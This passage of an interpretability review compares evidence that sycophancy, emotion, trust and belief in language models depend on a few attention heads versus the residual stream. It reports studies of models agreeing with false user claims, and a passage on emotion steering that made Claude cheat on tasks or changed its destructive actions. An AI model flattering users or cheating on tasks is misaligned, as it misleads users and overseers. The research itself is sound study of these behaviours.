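| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

In three of the four models, the decision heads matter almost as much for ordinary evidence as for persuasion. The gains in Qwen3 are small, partly because the model was so biased towards "cannot be determined" that even a large push towards the supported answer often failed to change its output. Its two heads still rank first and third out of 1,152. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads help select options more generally, and that persuasion can exploit this. They also note that the heads resemble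 ones that other researchers found in Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, while studying how it answers ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reached a similar view in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They tested four cues that push a model towards a wrong option: a social cue in which the user says they think the answer is B, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, a fake earlier answer by the model, and a worked example with the wrong label. The irrelevant fact involves no one else's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads reversed between 69 and 92 per cent of the wrong answers these cues caused, compared with at most 8 per cent for random sets of eight. When the researchers selected the heads without using one type of cue, those heads still reversed at least 60 per cent of the errors from that type. In Llama and OLMo, their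 strongest heads are the same ones that Sun and colleagues found.

One prompt makes it doubtful that the model is deferring to anyone. The user says they know nothing about the topic and are almost certainly wrong, then names an option. Gemma-2-2b chose that option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent without the cue. A model responding to the user's authority should have ignored the suggestion, so merely mentioning an option seems to have been enough to change the model's answer.

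The effect also shrinks outside multiple choice. Gupta and colleagues patched the heads they had identified while models answered in free text. In Gemma-2-2b this reversed 15.6 per cent of the sycophantic changes, whereas a very similar patch had reversed 80 per cent of the errors caused by suggested answers in multiple choice. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 7.1 per cent, barely more than patching random heads did. Model size may also matter, since the effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B than in the smaller models.

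These results are a strong reason not to infer social sparsity from the decision heads, but they don't rule out social sparsity itself. Free-text sycophancy could depend on another small set of heads, and Genadi and colleagues reduced it in Llama 3.2 by steering selected heads. The two settings also overlap somewhat. When a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, patching the heads that Gupta and colleagues had identified reversed 75 per cent of the retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

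### Agreement without a list of options

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) tested whether models agree when a user asserts an answer to a trivia question. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve models by how much their output differed between true and false assertions. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing a shared set of 13 of the 208 heads raised agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while the model's accuracy at judging statements on their own only changed from 69 to 70 per cent. A few heads therefore had a large effect on deference in particular. This is probably the best reply to the objection about multiple choice, because the task doesn't depend on choosing among four options.

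But Pandey chose these heads because they also ranked highly when the model judged isolated statements, with no user present. They carry a signal that something is false, which isn't a relational concept. The model apparently uses this signal to disagree with the user, so removing it makes the model more agreeable. This doesn't show that the heads represent the user or the relationship.

Questions of opinion come closer to pure deference, because there is no fact for the model to get wrong. Pandey found that many of the same heads ranked highly for agreement with opinions, but they wrote in an almost unrelated direction. Silencing them changed how often the model agreed only slightly and in no consistent direction, so the causal result was weakest in the most clearly social version of the task.

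In the largest models, the answer also depends on the kind of intervention. At 70 billion parameters, patching the shared heads was enough to restore the original behaviour, but ablating them didn't reliably remove it, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of three modes of sycophancy, reports that the computation is even more distributed. All three modes used largely overlapping heads, and ablating the top heads of the most specialised mode disrupted less than 5 per cent of the layer's causal effect. So a mode could be compact enough to read or steer easily even if the computation behind it is spread out.

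### The missing comparison with valence

Neither Genadi and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments with a valence concept, so even conclusive evidence that sycophancy depends on a few heads would not show that it depends on fewer heads than valence does. If joy or sadness also depends on only a few heads, as some studies of emotion suggest, the conjectured difference would not exist.

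The persuasion experiment includes emotional appeals, but it measures which option the model picks, not how the model represents the emotion in the argument. Sun and colleagues altered the decision heads using only appeals to logic and credibility, then tested the models on emotional appeals. Accuracy on these rose by 12 to 44 points, so emotional arguments evidently affect the answer through the same heads. If anything, this is further evidence that the decision heads handle options regardless of what makes one attractive.

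Pandey's study comes closest to having a valence control. It compared the top heads for sycophancy with those for unrelated tasks, including sentiment, and found 4 to 7 times as much overlap as expected by chance. For tasks that involved judging correctness, the overlap was 12 to 25 times chance. Sentiment therefore seems to use a partly different set of heads. However, Pandey selected the same number of top heads for every task within a model, so the comparison can't show whether sentiment needs more heads than sycophancy.

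A direct test could start with multiple choice, the format with the strongest evidence for sparsity. The model would read a short story about four people and choose who is saddest, or whom the narrator trusts. Researchers would patch each head with its activations from a version of the story with a different answer, then rank the heads by their effect on the choice. If L17H24 ranked first for both questions in Llama-3, its importance would come from its role in choosing an option. Researchers could then ask the model to continue the story in its own words and count how many heads they had to patch to change the sadness or the trust in the continuation. If the conjecture is right, changing the trust would require patching fewer heads.

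## The view that emotion depends on a few heads too

Overstreet's contrast holds only if valence is spread over many heads. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, the paper that gave him the idea of looking at individual heads, suggests otherwise. In it, Wang and colleagues traced six emotions through Llama-3.2-3B and concluded that a handful of heads in each layer account for most of the processing. Other researchers have found small sets of heads for positive and negative sentiment. There is also good evidence that a probe can read valence from the residual stream in many layers and models. These findings are compatible, because every later layer can read what a few heads write to the residual stream.

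### Finding heads for six emotions

Wang and colleagues wanted to vary the emotion without varying the content. They had a language model write 160 neutral everyday scenarios and give each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. None of the resulting 480 event descriptions named an emotion. Llama then replied to each description six times, once for each of anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger". About 99 per cent of the replies expressed the requested emotion.

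For each event, the researchers took the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token under each of the six instructions, then subtracted the average of the six from each vector. This removed the event itself, which the six versions shared. For each emotion, they then averaged the remainders over all events to get one direction per layer. Each direction is a difference of means, with the other emotions as the baseline.

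They then ablated one head at a time and measured how far the residual stream moved back along the emotion's direction. On a second set of events, they ablated the highest-ranked heads in every layer at once, from one to eight per layer, and added up the losses. The total loss rose steeply over the first few heads and then levelled off, while ablating random heads had little effect. In the reverse test, they removed the instruction and added the average activity for an emotion to the top heads. The score again rose steeply before levelling off.

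The researchers conclude that these heads are both necessary and sufficient for emotional expression. But they scored these tests using the direction inside the model, not the text it wrote. Llama might still have produced an angry reply with eight heads per layer switched off. They also selected the heads using the same score, so some effect on new events was to be expected.

### How few is a few?

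Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads, 24 in each of its 28 layers. Two heads per layer make 56, or 8 per cent of the total, and eight per layer make 224, or a third. Both are far more than the single head that dominated persuasion in a Llama-3 model.

To control the emotion of whole replies, Wang and colleagues built larger circuits that also included MLP neurons. They allowed 560 components per emotion, an average of ten for each of the 28 attention and 28 MLP blocks. Every block received a minimum number, and the rest went to the blocks with the most influence on the final emotion. Adding the average activity for an emotion to its circuit produced the intended emotion in 99.65 per cent of replies, compared with 91.22 per cent for steering the residual stream.

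Surprise accounts for nearly two thirds of that gap. Steering produced surprise in only 68 per cent of replies, while the circuit produced it in all of them. The comparison also favours the circuit because it covered all the model's layers, while steering covered only layers 11 to 20. Most of the model's neurons and heads lie outside the circuit, so its success is good evidence that a limited set of components can produce an emotion. But it doesn't show that the heads could do so without the neurons.

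The circuits for different emotions shared an average of 0.454 of their heads and 0.056 of their neurons, by the study's overlap measure. The researchers infer that the emotions share attention pathways but have their own neurons. Part of this difference would be expected by chance, though. If each circuit takes ten of the 24 heads in a layer, two random selections will share about 0.42 of their heads on average, or about 0.26 if overlap is measured as a fraction of all the heads in either circuit. Two random selections of ten from a layer's 8,192 neurons would share almost none. The overlap in heads may therefore be only slightly above chance, whereas the overlap in neurons is far above chance despite being small.

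A replication in Qwen2.5-7B gave weaker results for the heads. The table shows how much the emotion score fell, averaged here over the six emotions.

| Heads ablated per layer | Loss with selected heads | Loss with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 129 |
| 2 | 201 | 171 |
| 4 | 312 | 210 |
| 8 | 512 | 323 |

Ablating one random head per layer did more damage than ablating the top-ranked one. The loss also kept growing as more heads were ablated, and ablating eight had two and a half times the effect of ablating two. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to emotion, which may explain the large effect of random heads. The choice of heads mattered more when emotional activity was added. With eight heads per layer, the score rose by 165 on average for the selected heads and by 22 for random ones.

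The clean result in Llama didn't carry over to Qwen, the second model the researchers tried. Even at double strength, driving the full circuit in Qwen produced the intended emotion in only 66 per cent of replies, with rates of 100 per cent for disgust and 18 per cent for anger. Steering did worse overall, with rates above 90 per cent for happiness and surprise but below 5 per cent for the other four emotions. The researchers suspect that safety training makes it harder to get the model to express negative emotions.

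### An instruction that only attention could deliver

The six versions of each prompt differ only in the emotion named in the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's message. They all end with the same token, so the vector at that token is identical in all six versions at the start of the first layer, and only attention heads can move information about the emotion to that position.

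The same would be true of "Always reply in French" or "Always reply in verse". The design guaranteed that some heads would matter, so only their number is informative. Even the number may reflect instruction-following more than emotion, since a head that fetches the requested style would look like an emotion head in this experiment. Wang and colleagues could test this by repeating the procedure with styles that have no emotional content. If the same heads mattered most, they would be heads for following instructions.

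The experiment also provides little evidence about valence. Its events include good and bad outcomes, such as a manager praising a report or asking for it to be redone, but subtracting the average over the six instructions removed that difference. The remainder distinguishes anger from sadness, fear and disgust, although all four are unpleasant.

Researchers could test valence directly with the same 480 descriptions. They would leave out the emotional instruction, patch each head between the good and bad outcomes of a scenario, and count how many heads it took to change the tone of the reply. The information would still have to reach the last token through attention, but the model would have to infer from the description how good or bad the event was.

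### Emotions that the model has to infer

Two studies come closer to this, because their prompts don't tell the model which emotion to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on people's descriptions of events in their own lives. The models had to name the emotion each person had reported. The researchers patched activations at the last token from one description into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first description.

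In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching the attention output worked only around layers 9 to 11, and patching the MLP output worked in slightly later layers. Patching the residual stream had no effect in early layers but worked well from about layer 10 onwards, where probe accuracy also stopped rising. The other models showed the same pattern in their middle layers. Attention seems to gather information about the emotion in a few layers, and the residual stream then carries it to the end of the model.

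This explains how valence can be available throughout the later layers without hundreds of heads putting it there. It doesn't establish that only a few heads put it there, because Tak and colleagues patched the output of all heads together, in windows of five layers. In the 1B model, such a window contains 160 of the 512 heads, and anywhere from one to all 160 could have carried the emotion.

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in models that accept images. They edited emotional images to make them neutral, kept the text the same and patched heads from one version to the other. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, few of the important heads were common to all four emotions they studied. But sadness, anger and fear shared a cluster of heads, which suggests that some heads respond to negative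 valence in general. In later layers, mostly the same heads were important for every emotion.

Masking the heads identified for anger made the model much worse at expressing it, while masking random heads had little effect. Strengthening attention to the image in the most important heads also improved emotion recognition. Ten heads per emotion, 3.6 per cent of the model's heads, worked best on average. On one test, the score rose from 53.9 to 59.1. Strengthening the same number of random heads raised it to 56.4, nearly half of that gain, so the masking experiment is better evidence that emotion depends on a few heads.

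These studies have the model recognise emotion, such as sadness in an image, while *Do LLMs "Feel"?* has it write with emotion. The two tasks may not depend on the same heads. The studies agree that attention collects emotional information before the later layers use it.

### One direction for sentiment and nine heads

Research on sentiment had already found a broad direction and a small circuit in the same model. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, short film reviews in which the adjective and the verb were both positive or both negative. Each review ended with "Conclusion: This movie is", which the model had to continue. Five methods of finding a sentiment direction, including difference of means and logistic regression, gave similar results. Directions found with a few dozen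 words also picked out positive and negative words in ordinary web text.

Patching showed how the sentiment reached the answer:

1. Some heads copied it from the adjective and the verb to the word "movie" in the conclusion.
2. Later heads read it from "movie" or directly from the adjective and the verb.
3. These heads wrote it at the last token, where it made a word like "great" or "terrible" more likely.

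The researchers counted nine of the model's 144 attention heads as part of the circuit. Six had clear effects, and the other three appeared when the researchers lowered the threshold. Patching the circuit's input at the adjective and the verb reversed 97 per cent of the predictions, and patching only the part along the sentiment direction reversed 58 per cent. So the heads relied heavily on a direction that a probe can read from the residual stream.

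Sentiment was also partly concentrated at certain token positions. Tigges and colleagues tested a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, on real film reviews that it had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, and removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82 per cent. A comma has no valence, so the model must have collected sentiment there from the words before it. A probe applied at a comma could therefore detect valence easily even if only a few heads had moved it there.

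In their most useful case for the conjecture, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. The story contains both a positive and a negative attitude, so the model has to connect the right one to John. In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers identified five of the 1,024 heads as key to the final answer, along with others that passed information to the names. They didn't map the full circuit.

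The film review task also used few heads, though it didn't require a link between a person and a feeling. That counts against an argument Overstreet could make, that this task used few heads because it required such a link. We can't tell from the two counts which task is sparser, because they come from different models and only one was meant to be complete.

Another of their findings is relevant to "not good", the example of valence that depends on two tokens. In GPT-2 small, one neuron responds to "hesitate" after a negation. An early head that contributes to this neuron attends from "hesitate" to "not", but not to "always" in the same position. This is only one example, but it fits the argument that a model needs attention to combine several words, whether or not the concept is relational.

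### Does the head carry a feeling or a word?

A head can change the sentiment of a text without representing sentiment. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", which GPT-2 can only complete well by replacing "good" with a negative word. Head 5 in layer 7 moves information from the label "Negative" to the last token and helps this replacement. Head 1 in layer 10 moves information from "good" and hinders it.

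The researchers then had GPT-2 rewrite sentences from film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Without intervention, the model succeeded less than half the time. When they amplified what the first of these heads, one of 144 in the model, copied from the label, the success rate rose above 90 per cent, and the new sentences followed the originals about as closely as before.

However, the label was in the prompt, just as the emotion was in the system prompt for Wang and colleagues, so the head may simply pass on an instruction. There is a similar doubt about the other head, which seems to copy the adjective regardless of whether the finished sentence is positive or negative. It had worked against the correct answer, but it helps when the prompt ends in "This movie is not" and the right continuation is "good".

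Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the sentiment requires MLPs, especially in GPT-2. The heads bring together the old word and the new label, and the MLPs help turn them into a new word, so counting only heads leaves out the MLPs' part of the computation.

### Valence directions in a larger model

The best evidence for broad valence directions is still Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion directions that differed in valence and in arousal, which separates excitement from contentment and panic from gloom. People's ratings of emotions are organised similarly. The directions also applied across many kinds of text.

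Steering with these directions changed behaviour that had little to do with emotional language. Peiris (2026) recounts in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that adding the direction for desperation made Claude more likely to cheat on a task, although its writing remained composed. Steering away from calm also led to more cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. The directions therefore have causal effects, and simple averages over the residual stream were enough to find them.

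We can't use steering to determine how many heads normally produce an emotion's direction, because steering adds the direction from outside and bypasses the components that would otherwise write it. The steering result could be the same whether three heads or three hundred normally produce desperation.

Easy decoding isn't evidence that emotion depends on many heads either. *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, an early study by Gagne and Dayan (2023), used a model's hidden states partway through a sentence to predict the sentence's final sentiment. Its predictions were well calibrated for valence and anxiety, as well as for admiration and annoyance, which usually have a target. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) decoded emotions without a language model's internal states, by averaging static word vectors, which assign each word the same numbers in every context. This method could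 identify an emotion even in texts that never named it, because stories about desperate people contain words like "arrest" and "debt".

A transformer starts from embeddings of this kind, so many tokens carry some valence before any head runs. Valence could therefore look widespread in the residual stream even if the model's behaviour depends on a few heads that collect it.

In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that emotion affects many heads. They summarised where a model's heads attend and trained a classifier to identify a passage's emotional tone from these summaries. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time. Attention was spread over longer distances in excited passages and concentrated nearby in sad ones. It also differed in sharpness and in how it changed from layer to layer.

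But Reichman and colleagues combined the measurements across heads and layers, so a large change in some heads could have produced part of the pattern. Where a head attends also differs from what information it passes on. Sad and excited passages differ in phrase length, word choice and punctuation, all of which can shift attention even if no head carries the emotion. Their result is compatible with a widespread effect, but it doesn't test how many heads the model needs.

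### Whose emotion is it?

According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues also found that Claude has separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. This distinction looks relational because "the other person is afraid" requires two parties, unlike "there is fear in this text." The directions for the present speaker overlapped with those from third-person stories, which suggests that the model reuses its general emotion concepts and keeps track of whose emotion it is.

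Averages evidently separated the two speakers without trouble, which would be unexpected if the residual stream blurred relational information as Overstreet proposed. This is direct evidence that one relational feature can be read from the residual stream of a large model, although nobody has shown how many heads supply it. Tracking the other speaker's fear is also different from representing trust between the two, so any wider conclusion about relational concepts is an inference.

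In another example, Tak and colleagues looked for both emotions and the judgements that psychologists think give rise to them, including how pleasant an event was and whether someone else had caused it. They found a direction for each judgement in the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B and added it at layer 9. Increasing pleasantness made the model name joy and pride more often. Increasing other people's responsibility for the event made it name anger more often, and decreasing it led to more guilt.

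Pleasantness is close to valence, while responsibility distinguishes between the person telling the story and another party. The researchers could change both from the same layer with the same method. They didn't compare individual heads, and causing an event is a simpler relation than trusting someone. Still, nothing suggested that the relational judgement couldn't be changed through a direction in the residual stream.

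Peiris raises a more basic problem for the contrast. Emotion directions may track situations rather than emotions, such as having few options left or being monitored, which correlate with emotions because people describe such situations emotionally. In Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards negative emotions reduced them. Steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, also reduced them. Peiris suggests that all of these directions change how much care a situation seems to require from the model.

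If that is right, a direction labelled "fear" could partly represent being watched, so comparing its heads with those for "being watched" would mean comparing overlapping concepts. Researchers could use the separate speaker representations to avoid this. They could patch heads between versions of a text that keep the emotion and wording as similar as possible and change only whether the speaker or the listener is afraid, and then between versions in which the speaker is afraid or content. If the conjecture is right, changing who is afraid should take fewer heads than changing the valence.

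### How much of the contrast survives

The available counts for emotion and sentiment aren't obviously higher than those for sycophancy.

| Study | Task and model | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Continue a film review, GPT-2 small | 9 | 6% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Match a mood to one of two people, Pythia-2.8b | 5 key heads, circuit incomplete | 0.5% |
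| *Do LLMs "Feel"?* | Reply in a named emotion, Llama-3.2-3B | 56, at two per layer | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Describe the emotion in an image, Qwen3-VL-4B | 41 | 3.6% |

The comparable shares for sycophancy were about 4 per cent in one model and 6 per cent in another. These figures can't rank the concepts, because the studies used different thresholds, interventions and measures of success. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that valence depends on the whole model while deference depends on a few heads. The single dominant head in the persuasion experiments mattered almost as much without any persuasion, so it isn't good evidence of an exception.

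There is good evidence that valence can be decoded from many parts of a model. The claim that many heads also cause it is not comparably supported, and the sentiment circuits are evidence against it, at least for short prompts in small models. Relational concepts could still depend on fewer heads than valence does, but there is no reason to expect this from the evidence. Overstreet's remaining claim is mainly that relational concepts, unlike valence, are hard to decode from the residual stream and easy to decode from the right heads. Probes for trust can test this, but they can't establish what any head causes.

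## Trust and social identity read from heads and from the residual stream

If Overstreet is right, a probe should detect trust more accurately in the best attention heads than in the residual stream. Two studies have looked for a social concept in both places, though neither set out to test his conjecture. One found trust at least as easy to decode from the stream as from the heads. The other found that the best heads captured differences between demographic groups much better than the stream did.

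### Trust in product reviews

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used 1,400 accounts people wrote about their purchases. Readers rated how trustworthy each account seemed. The writers reported their own emotions and their judgements of the experience, such as how fair or pleasant it was. The researchers converted every five-point rating into a yes-or-no label, counting 3 and above as yes.

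They gave the accounts to Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B and asked each model to rate the trustworthiness as "high" or "low". They saved the output of every head at the last token before the answer and trained a logistic regression probe on each one. The probe on the best head reached 66.5 per cent accuracy in Llama, 61.8 per cent in Qwen and 66.9 per cent in Mistral.

The researchers then trained probes on the residual stream, after the attention heads and after the MLP in each layer. They found trust "equally or more decodable" there, with accuracy peaking between about layers 18 and 24 in all three models. This is direct evidence that a trained probe can detect this kind of trust without reading individual heads. In at least one model, Llama, the signal also wasn't confined to a few heads, since informative heads appeared from the early layers to the late ones.

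However, all of these accuracies are low. The published scores imply that about 55 per cent of the test accounts had the label "high", so a probe that always predicted "high" would be right that often. The test set also had only 280 accounts, and each model has roughly a thousand heads. If that many independent probes predicted labels at random, the best would get about 60 per cent right, which is close to the accuracy of Qwen's best head.

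The location of the best head also seems unreliable. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, the best accuracy changed by less than 4 points in each model, but the best layer moved from 24 to 16 in Llama, from 25 to 2 in Qwen and from 32 to 10 in Mistral. We would expect a more stable location if trust depended on a few special heads.

This is also a narrow kind of trust. A reader's confidence in a reviewer may depend on how detailed or balanced the review is, and a model can detect both without working out who trusts whom. Applying the result to Ana's trust in Ben, or to a user's trust in the model, is an inference. The researchers didn't patch or steer any heads, so they don't know which heads affect the model's rating.

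### Trust beside joy and fairness

Yeo and colleagues also trained probes for 28 of the writers' judgements and emotions on the same activations. This is the nearest thing to a matched comparison of relational and valence concepts, because the texts, heads, token and type of probe were the same. Fairness, which usually concerns how one party treats another, and joy, a valence concept, were among the concepts that the heads represented best. The heads also represented certainty and the writer's own responsibility well, but disgust and difficulty badly. The researchers didn't single out anger or pleasantness, the variable closest to valence itself, as strong or weak.

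If Overstreet's conjecture is right, fairness should fall behind joy when the probe moves from the attention heads to the residual stream. Yeo and colleagues describe the patterns in the heads and the stream as very similar, but their examples of the concepts best represented in the stream include joy and not fairness. That could be a small sign of the predicted drop, or they may have given fewer examples.

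The comparison gives little evidence about sparsity, because each concept's score came from its single best head, which could do well even if every head carried the concept. The scores are also F1 scores, which depend on how common a label is. A probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.89 if 80 per cent of writers reported joy, but only 0.46 if 30 per cent did. Some of the ranking could therefore reflect how often writers reported each emotion. The prompt also included a question about trustworthiness, which may have made trust easier to find than in ordinary text.

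Researchers could fix most of this without new data. They could score heads by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common a label is, and count those that beat the best scores from shuffled labels. They could also compare fair and unfair experiences that the writers found equally pleasant. Overstreet's conjecture would gain support if fewer heads beat those shuffled-label scores for fairness than for pleasantness.

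### How heads arrange demographic groups

Robbani's comparison of demographic groups in Mistral-7B, by contrast, involved no trained probe. The survey distance between two groups is the gap between their answers, averaged over up to 300 questions from the Pew Research Center. The score for a head or a layer is the rank correlation between these survey distances and the distances between the groups' activations:

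$$\rho_\ell = \text{Spearman}\left(D^{\text{survey}}_{ij},\; D^{\ell}_{ij}\right)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are two groups of the same type and $\ell$ is the location in the model. A score of 1 would mean that the activations rank the pairs in exactly the same order as the surveys do, from most alike to most different.

Before correction, the best head scored higher than the best layer of the residual stream for all six types of group. The corrected columns show the scores when Robbani chose each head or layer using three wordings of the description and tested it on a fourth.

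| Type of group | Best head | Best stream layer | Head, corrected | Stream, corrected | Random projection, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
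| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The residual stream has only 33 locations to choose from, far fewer than the number of heads. To see how high the best head could score by chance, Robbani shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and recorded the best head's score each time. The cutoff for the top 5 per cent of these scores was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. An uncorrected 0.45 for race and religion is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

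Robbani made the random projections by multiplying the stream by fixed tables of random numbers, which produced 1,024 short vectors, the same number and length as the heads' vectors. Such projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so they should score about the same as the stream unless short vectors score better just because they are short. They scored within 0.03 of the stream in every type, so neither the length of the heads' vectors nor the number of candidates explains why the heads scored higher.

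The control doesn't show that the stream lacks the information. A random projection mixes all the stream's dimensions together, but a well-chosen one could pick out the dimensions that the best head writes to.

The match could also have come from the wording of the descriptions, since "Democrat" and "Republican" are different words as well as different groups. Robbani used a small text-embedding model to estimate how similar the descriptions were and removed that part of the correlation. For one head in layer 11 (L11H16), the remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.59 in five of the six types, with race and religion again the exception at 0.23. Heads also did better than the residual stream in Qwen3-8B and two models trained from it, though Robbani didn't repeat the projection control on those models.

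A concept can be spread over many heads even when the best head scores higher than the residual stream. For age and party and for education and income, between 84 and 92 per cent of all heads scored above 0.3, so the information was spread over most of the model. For race and religion, 5 per cent did. In every type of group, the average head score in each quarter of the model's layers was lower than the score of the stream's best layer.

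### Well arranged and hardly used

This information barely influenced the model's answers, as the tiny effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt had suggested. Robbani also patched activations from one group's prompt into another's and checked whether the predicted survey answers moved towards those of the first group. Patching L11H16 alone didn't reliably shift the answers in the right direction for any of the three types tested, and for race and religion it moved them the wrong way.

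Patching all 32 heads in layer 11 had a clear effect for only one type, race and ideology, where it produced 42 per cent of the shift from replacing the identity in the prompt. This was one of the types the heads represented least faithfully. For the types they represented most faithfully, no single layer had an effect that survived correction for the number of layers tested. Robbani used only 12 pairs of groups per type and patched mostly one layer at a time, so the model might still use identity through several layers at once.

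Part of the explanation may be that the arrangement weakens when the model has to answer a question. For religion and party, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.23 when the prompt included a survey question. A head that looks informative when the model reads only a description may therefore be a poor place to monitor the model during a task.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yeo and colleagues trained a probe at every location, while Robbani compared whole vectors without training. The two methods can give different results even on the same activations, because only a trained probe can give little or no weight to dimensions that don't help.

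Robbani's trained probes, which predicted how each group would answer a survey question, fit this explanation. A probe on L11H16 came 21 to 31 per cent closer to the real answers than the model's own answers did, and a probe on the whole of layer 11 came 22 to 30 per cent closer, so the head no longer had a large lead. This is only weak support, because the probes had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. Predicting the average answer of the other groups did better than either probe.

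The concepts also differ, since trustworthiness was a single yes-or-no label, while Robbani tested the arrangement of up to 33 groups at once. Demographic identity also isn't relational. The two results are compatible, and neither supports a special role for heads in relational concepts.

### What a character believes

Belief is a better test, because a model has to keep what a character thinks separate from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk."

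The researchers trained two probes on every head in Mistral-7B at the last token. One predicted whether the statement was true, and the other whether Noor would believe it. The first probe could predict truth from many heads, across most of the layers. The second did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a group in the middle layers.

This looks like the pattern Overstreet had in mind, since a relational concept is readable from fewer heads than a non-relational one, with the same texts and tokens for both. But the question about Noor is also harder. To judge whether the statement is true, the model has to compare it with what is in the pitcher. To judge whether Noor believes it, the model must also account for whether she saw the swap and reverse the answer if she didn't. A linear probe can't perform that reversal, so it can detect Noor's belief only where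 the model has already performed it. A similarly complicated question with no people in it might be readable from just as few heads. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a question, or valence.

They also steered the heads with the most accurate probes, using a direction for false statements that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 per cent. Random directions in the most informative heads changed almost nothing. In DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share with both versions correct rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering DeepSeek seems mainly to have made it attribute false beliefs more often, regardless of whether the belief in the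 story was false.

Zhu and colleagues steered only heads, so their experiment doesn't show whether steering the residual stream would have worked as well. Their finding that few heads were informative may not hold for other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied similar probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video, and found that many heads captured the main character's belief.

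### Who can see whom

Noor's belief depends on what she can see. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, uses that kind of information. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. A sentence then specifies who can watch whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. This is close to the concept of being watched, although the one being watched is a character, not the model.

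The researchers patched the residual stream from a story in which the character could see the other's actions into one in which the character couldn't. They looked for the layers at which the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink:

1. Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23.
2. From layer 24 to layer 31, patching only that sentence or only the later question and answer tokens didn't work. Patching both did.
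3. After layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens was enough.

The researchers call this a lookback. The model places matching markers at the earlier sentence and at the later tokens. Attention heads then use the match to find the sentence and retrieve what it implies about the character's knowledge. So heads link the sentence to the later tokens, as the architectural argument for the conjecture requires, but the residual stream holds the relation before and after they do. Because the researchers patched whole vectors, the experiment can't show how many of the 512 heads in layers 24 to 31 take part.

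The model also uses lookbacks to connect a character with a container and a drink when nobody is watching anyone, so they aren't specific to social relations. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small set of heads tracked the positions of entities to retrieve their properties. If few heads turn out to handle who can see whom, they may be general lookup heads.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show that an accurate probe can be misleading in this setting. They gave models text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe could have done this simply by detecting that the word "believes" appeared a few tokens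 earlier.

The researchers then searched the same token for a small part of the activations that controlled the model's answer about Anna. Replacing that part changed the answer about reality nearly as much. It held the colour, but another small part of the residual stream, at the end of the question, determined whose view the model reported. Replacing this second part switched the answer between Anna's belief and reality every time, in three families of models. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

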